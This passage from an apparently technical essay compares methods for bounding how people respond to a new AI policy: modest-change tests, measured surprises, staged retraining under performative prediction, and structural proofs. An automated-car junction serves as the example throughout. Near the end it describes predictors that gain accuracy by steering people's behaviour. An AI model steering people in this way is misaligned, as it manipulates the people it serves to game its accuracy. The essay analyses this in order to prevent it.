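To judge whether a change is modest, Leeper and Zha divide its predicted direct effect by the standard deviation of such effects under the existing regime. If the result is well below 2, the effect is of a size that people see anyway, so it gives them no reason to suspect a new regime. Leeper and Zha found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers pass this test. They also simulated several changes in their model. The table gives the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of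 the direct effect:

| Monthly surprise in money growth, in standard deviations | Difference between regimes | Direct effect | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | Large | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 for 48 months | Large | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 for 4 months | Large | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 for 48 months | Small | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The surprises in the first and third rows add up to the same total. The small, persistent ones gradually convinced people that the regime had changed, and the resulting expectations-formation effect cancelled the direct effect. The large, brief ones convinced people almost at once, but people returned to their earlier belief when the surprises stopped. A central banker looking four years ahead can ignore that episode, but anyone verifying a safety specification that must hold every day has to account for it.

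The last row is a false alarm, because the direct effect is large but people's beliefs hardly change. The opposite error is more dangerous. Leeper and Zha warn that if people are not yet confident about the current regime, a change can pass the test and still shift their beliefs enough to spoil the forecast. Drivers who are still getting used to automated cars may be in this position.

The verifier could apply a similar test at the junction by counting encounters. For a driver used to cars that give way half the time, a shift to 55% amounts to two standard deviations after about 400 encounters. A shift to 75% takes 16 encounters, and a shift to always giving way takes four. A commuter who meets two such cars a day could therefore detect even the smallest of these changes within seven months, and could learn of it sooner from the news. A lasting change stays modest only until drivers can detect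 it. To derive a bound from modesty, the verifier would also need to know how strongly drivers respond to a slight change in belief, which depends on c.

Harrison (2014) applies Leeper and Zha's standard to central banks' announcements about future interest rates. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, adds that predictions based on unannounced policy changes are least credible when the changes are large, persistent and all in one direction, because people may then infer that the policy regime has changed. A car that always gives way makes a change that is large, persistent and all in one direction.

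The most useful policies may be the ones that would surprise the public most. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculated the best path for American interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. To follow it without an announcement, the Federal Reserve would have had to surprise the public by a large amount for several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli concede that this makes it less plausible that the public would keep being surprised. They still see value in such calculations when the surprises are small and the horizon is not too long.

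### Predicting from measured surprises

Kitagawa and Martinalli also consider policies that the central bank announces in advance. They use a method from McKay and Wolf's *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), which predicts the effects of a new policy rule from measured responses to surprises under the old one. The key condition is that policy affects people only through its current and expected future path. For example, a household that expects an interest rate of 3% next year must behave the same whether that rate follows from the central bank's usual rule or from a one-off decision.

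Under this condition, the analyst can imitate a new rule with a set of surprises. Some take effect at once, and others are news today about what the central bank will do later. The prediction is

x̃ = x + Θν

Here x is the path of the interest rate and the economy under the old rule. Each column of Θ is the measured response to one kind of surprise. The analyst chooses the sizes of the surprises, ν, so that the new path x̃ obeys the new rule in every period. People learn of all the surprises today, so they expect the new rule to hold from now on. An older method uses a new surprise in each period, so people never come to expect the new rule, and the Lucas critique applies.

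McKay and Wolf prove that their prediction is exactly right for a broad class of linear models, including many that economists built in response to Lucas. The analyst does not need to know which model in the class is true.

The idea carries over to the version of the junction in which a driver who waits will meet another car. Suppose a roadside sign tells drivers how many of the coming cars will give way before traffic returns to normal, and drivers believe it:

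| Coming cars that will give way | Share pulling out in front of the first one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 48.3% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 5 | 32.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% |
| All | 28.7% |

A developer who measures the response to an announcement about ten cars almost knows the response to a fully automated road, without estimating g, c or the discount factor.

The condition fails when an action also conveys information. McKay and Wolf give the example of models in which the policy maker knows something that the public doesn't, so a new rule changes what people can infer from each action. Similarly, if a car slows down only for drivers it has detected, a waiting driver who sees it slow can infer that it has detected them. The driver can no longer infer this if the rule changes and the car slows at every junction.

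The method also assumes that responses are proportional to the size of the change. At the original junction, where each encounter stands alone, suppose an analyst measures the response to a very small change and scales it up. For cars that give way 55% of the time, the analyst will predict that 15.1% of drivers pull out, close to the true figure of 15.4%. For cars that always give way, the prediction is 43.4%, but the true figure is 73.1%. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend their method more for comparing ways of steadying the economy around a given average than for policies that change the average, such as a new inflation target.

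Suitable surprises are also scarce. Imitating an arbitrary path of 40 quarters takes 40 distinct kinds of surprise, and McKay and Wolf had good measurements of two. The best combination of those two approximated several alternative rules well, but not a fixed interest rate. Martin Beraja's related method (2023) needs fewer kinds of surprise but, as McKay and Wolf explain, makes stronger assumptions about which variables enter people's decisions. This suggests that, with either method, an analyst who lacks measurements has to make the kind of assumptions about how people decide that the approach was meant to avoid. Both methods also assume that people's behaviour depends on expected policy in the same way under the new rule as under the old.

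The measurements are uncertain too. Kitagawa and Martinalli simulated a policy maker who treats the estimated responses as exact and one who allows for their uncertainty, and measured how much worse each did than someone who knew the true responses. The typical shortfall of the policy maker who ignored the uncertainty was almost eight times as large as the other's for unannounced policies, and three times as large for announced ones.

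### Deploying in stages

A developer can also introduce a new AI policy, see how people respond, retrain the system and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this process settles down. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone gaming the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of route predictions, which change the traffic they describe.

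Let w stand for the parameters of the deployed system, and D(w) for the distribution of data that people generate while it is in use. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if, for any two systems w and w′,

distance between D(w) and D(w′) ≤ ε × distance between w and w′

The distance on the left is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem also assumes two properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Its slope in w must rise at a rate of at least γ, so that the loss has a single minimum, and that slope may change by at most L per unit of change in the data. If ε < γ/L, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, where retraining on the new data returns the same system. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εL/γ.

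If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the system predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the system alternates between predicting 1 and 0, forever.

Stability is also a weaker property than it sounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer can check it with current data, but these data do not generally show how any other system would perform. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable point can have the highest loss in actual use. In a simple case of their example, the system's parameter w lies between −1 and 1, people respond with z = 0.75w, and the loss is w²/2 − wz. For a given z the best choice is w = z, so each round of retraining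 multiplies w by 0.75 and moves it towards 0. But the loss in actual use is −0.25w², which is highest at 0. Each round therefore lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it in actual use.

A further problem for a safety proof is that the loss may be unrelated to the specification. The developer who kept retraining cars on recent traffic could settle at a point where 73.1% of drivers pull out, which is stable but far above the 20% limit.

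A developer can get a real guarantee from staging by using a sensitivity bound to limit each step. Suppose the share of drivers who pull out rises by at most 1.5 points for every point by which cars give way more often. The share starts at 11.9%, so the developer can safely raise the chance of giving way by 5.4 points, wait for drivers to adapt, measure the new share and calculate the next step:

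| Chance that cars give way | Share pulling out once drivers have adapted | Largest safe next step, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.9% | 5.4 |
| 55.4% | 15.8% | 2.8 |
| 58.2% | 18.1% | 1.2 |
| 59.5% | 19.3% | 0.5 |

The share never exceeds 20%, apart from measurement error. But the steps shrink as the car's chance of giving way approaches about 60%, so the developer never tries a car that always gives way. The developer also needs a basis for the figure of 1.5. In the logit model it equals c/4, so assuming it amounts to assuming that c is at most 6.

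The guarantee also requires the developer to wait for drivers to adapt before measuring their response. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same system always produces the same response, whenever the developer deploys it. Drivers who are still learning violate this assumption. If the developer measures too early, finds the share of drivers who pull out still at 11.9%, and takes the full first step three times, cars will give way 66.2% of the time. Once drivers have adapted, 26.3% of them will pull out. Slow changes in preferences cause the same problem over a longer period.

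### Predictions that allow for their own effects

Retraining corrects a prediction only after people have responded to it. A system could instead predict their response in advance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon studied this possibility in 1954. If the outcome is a share between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true if published. If there are several, someone has to choose among them.

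The choice matters because a system can become accurate either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Training that rewards accuracy after deployment encourages both.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing the reward for steering events through predictions. They would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never select it for the consequences of its deployed predictions. In use, the predictor would treat publishing a prediction as an action and forecast its effects. If several predictions would each come true once published, separate code would choose among them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as which outcome is safer. If none would, the code could choose one that would be close to correct.

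Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors. The result does not cover mistakes due to a lack of data, such as misjudging the response to an untried policy because the only traffic data predate it. The design also allows developers to add data from after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, but the theorem covers only a single predictor, not a series of retrained ones.

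### Comparing the assumptions and guarantees

The table compares the four approaches with a structural proof that covers every g from −1 to 1. The last column concerns a single car that always gives way:

| Approach | Main assumption about people | Guarantee if the assumption holds | Result for a car that always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible behaviour | The list of possible actions is complete | Holds for all beliefs and preferences | Up to 100% may pull out |
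| Modest changes | People do not revise their beliefs | An approximate forecast for small or brief changes | None, since drivers soon notice |
| Measured surprises | People respond only to the expected path of policy, and in proportion | A forecast with sampling error | 43.4% by scaling up small surprises; 73.1% if the developer announces and tests the policy itself |
| Staged deployment | Responses are repeatable and no steeper than a known rate | The limit holds at every stage | None, since the trial stops near 60% |
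| Structural proof | Payoffs and taste shocks stay within stated limits under the new policy | A bound for untried policies | At most 73.1% pull out |

Stronger assumptions do not always bring stronger guarantees. McKay and Wolf's method assumes more about people than full nondeterminism does, yet it yields only a forecast, and a verifier must add a margin for error before using it. Staged deployment needs only one number about drivers' responses and gives a true bound, but only for policies close to ones the developer has already tried. The structural proof covers a policy that nobody has tried, but it requires the most detailed assumptions about what drivers want.
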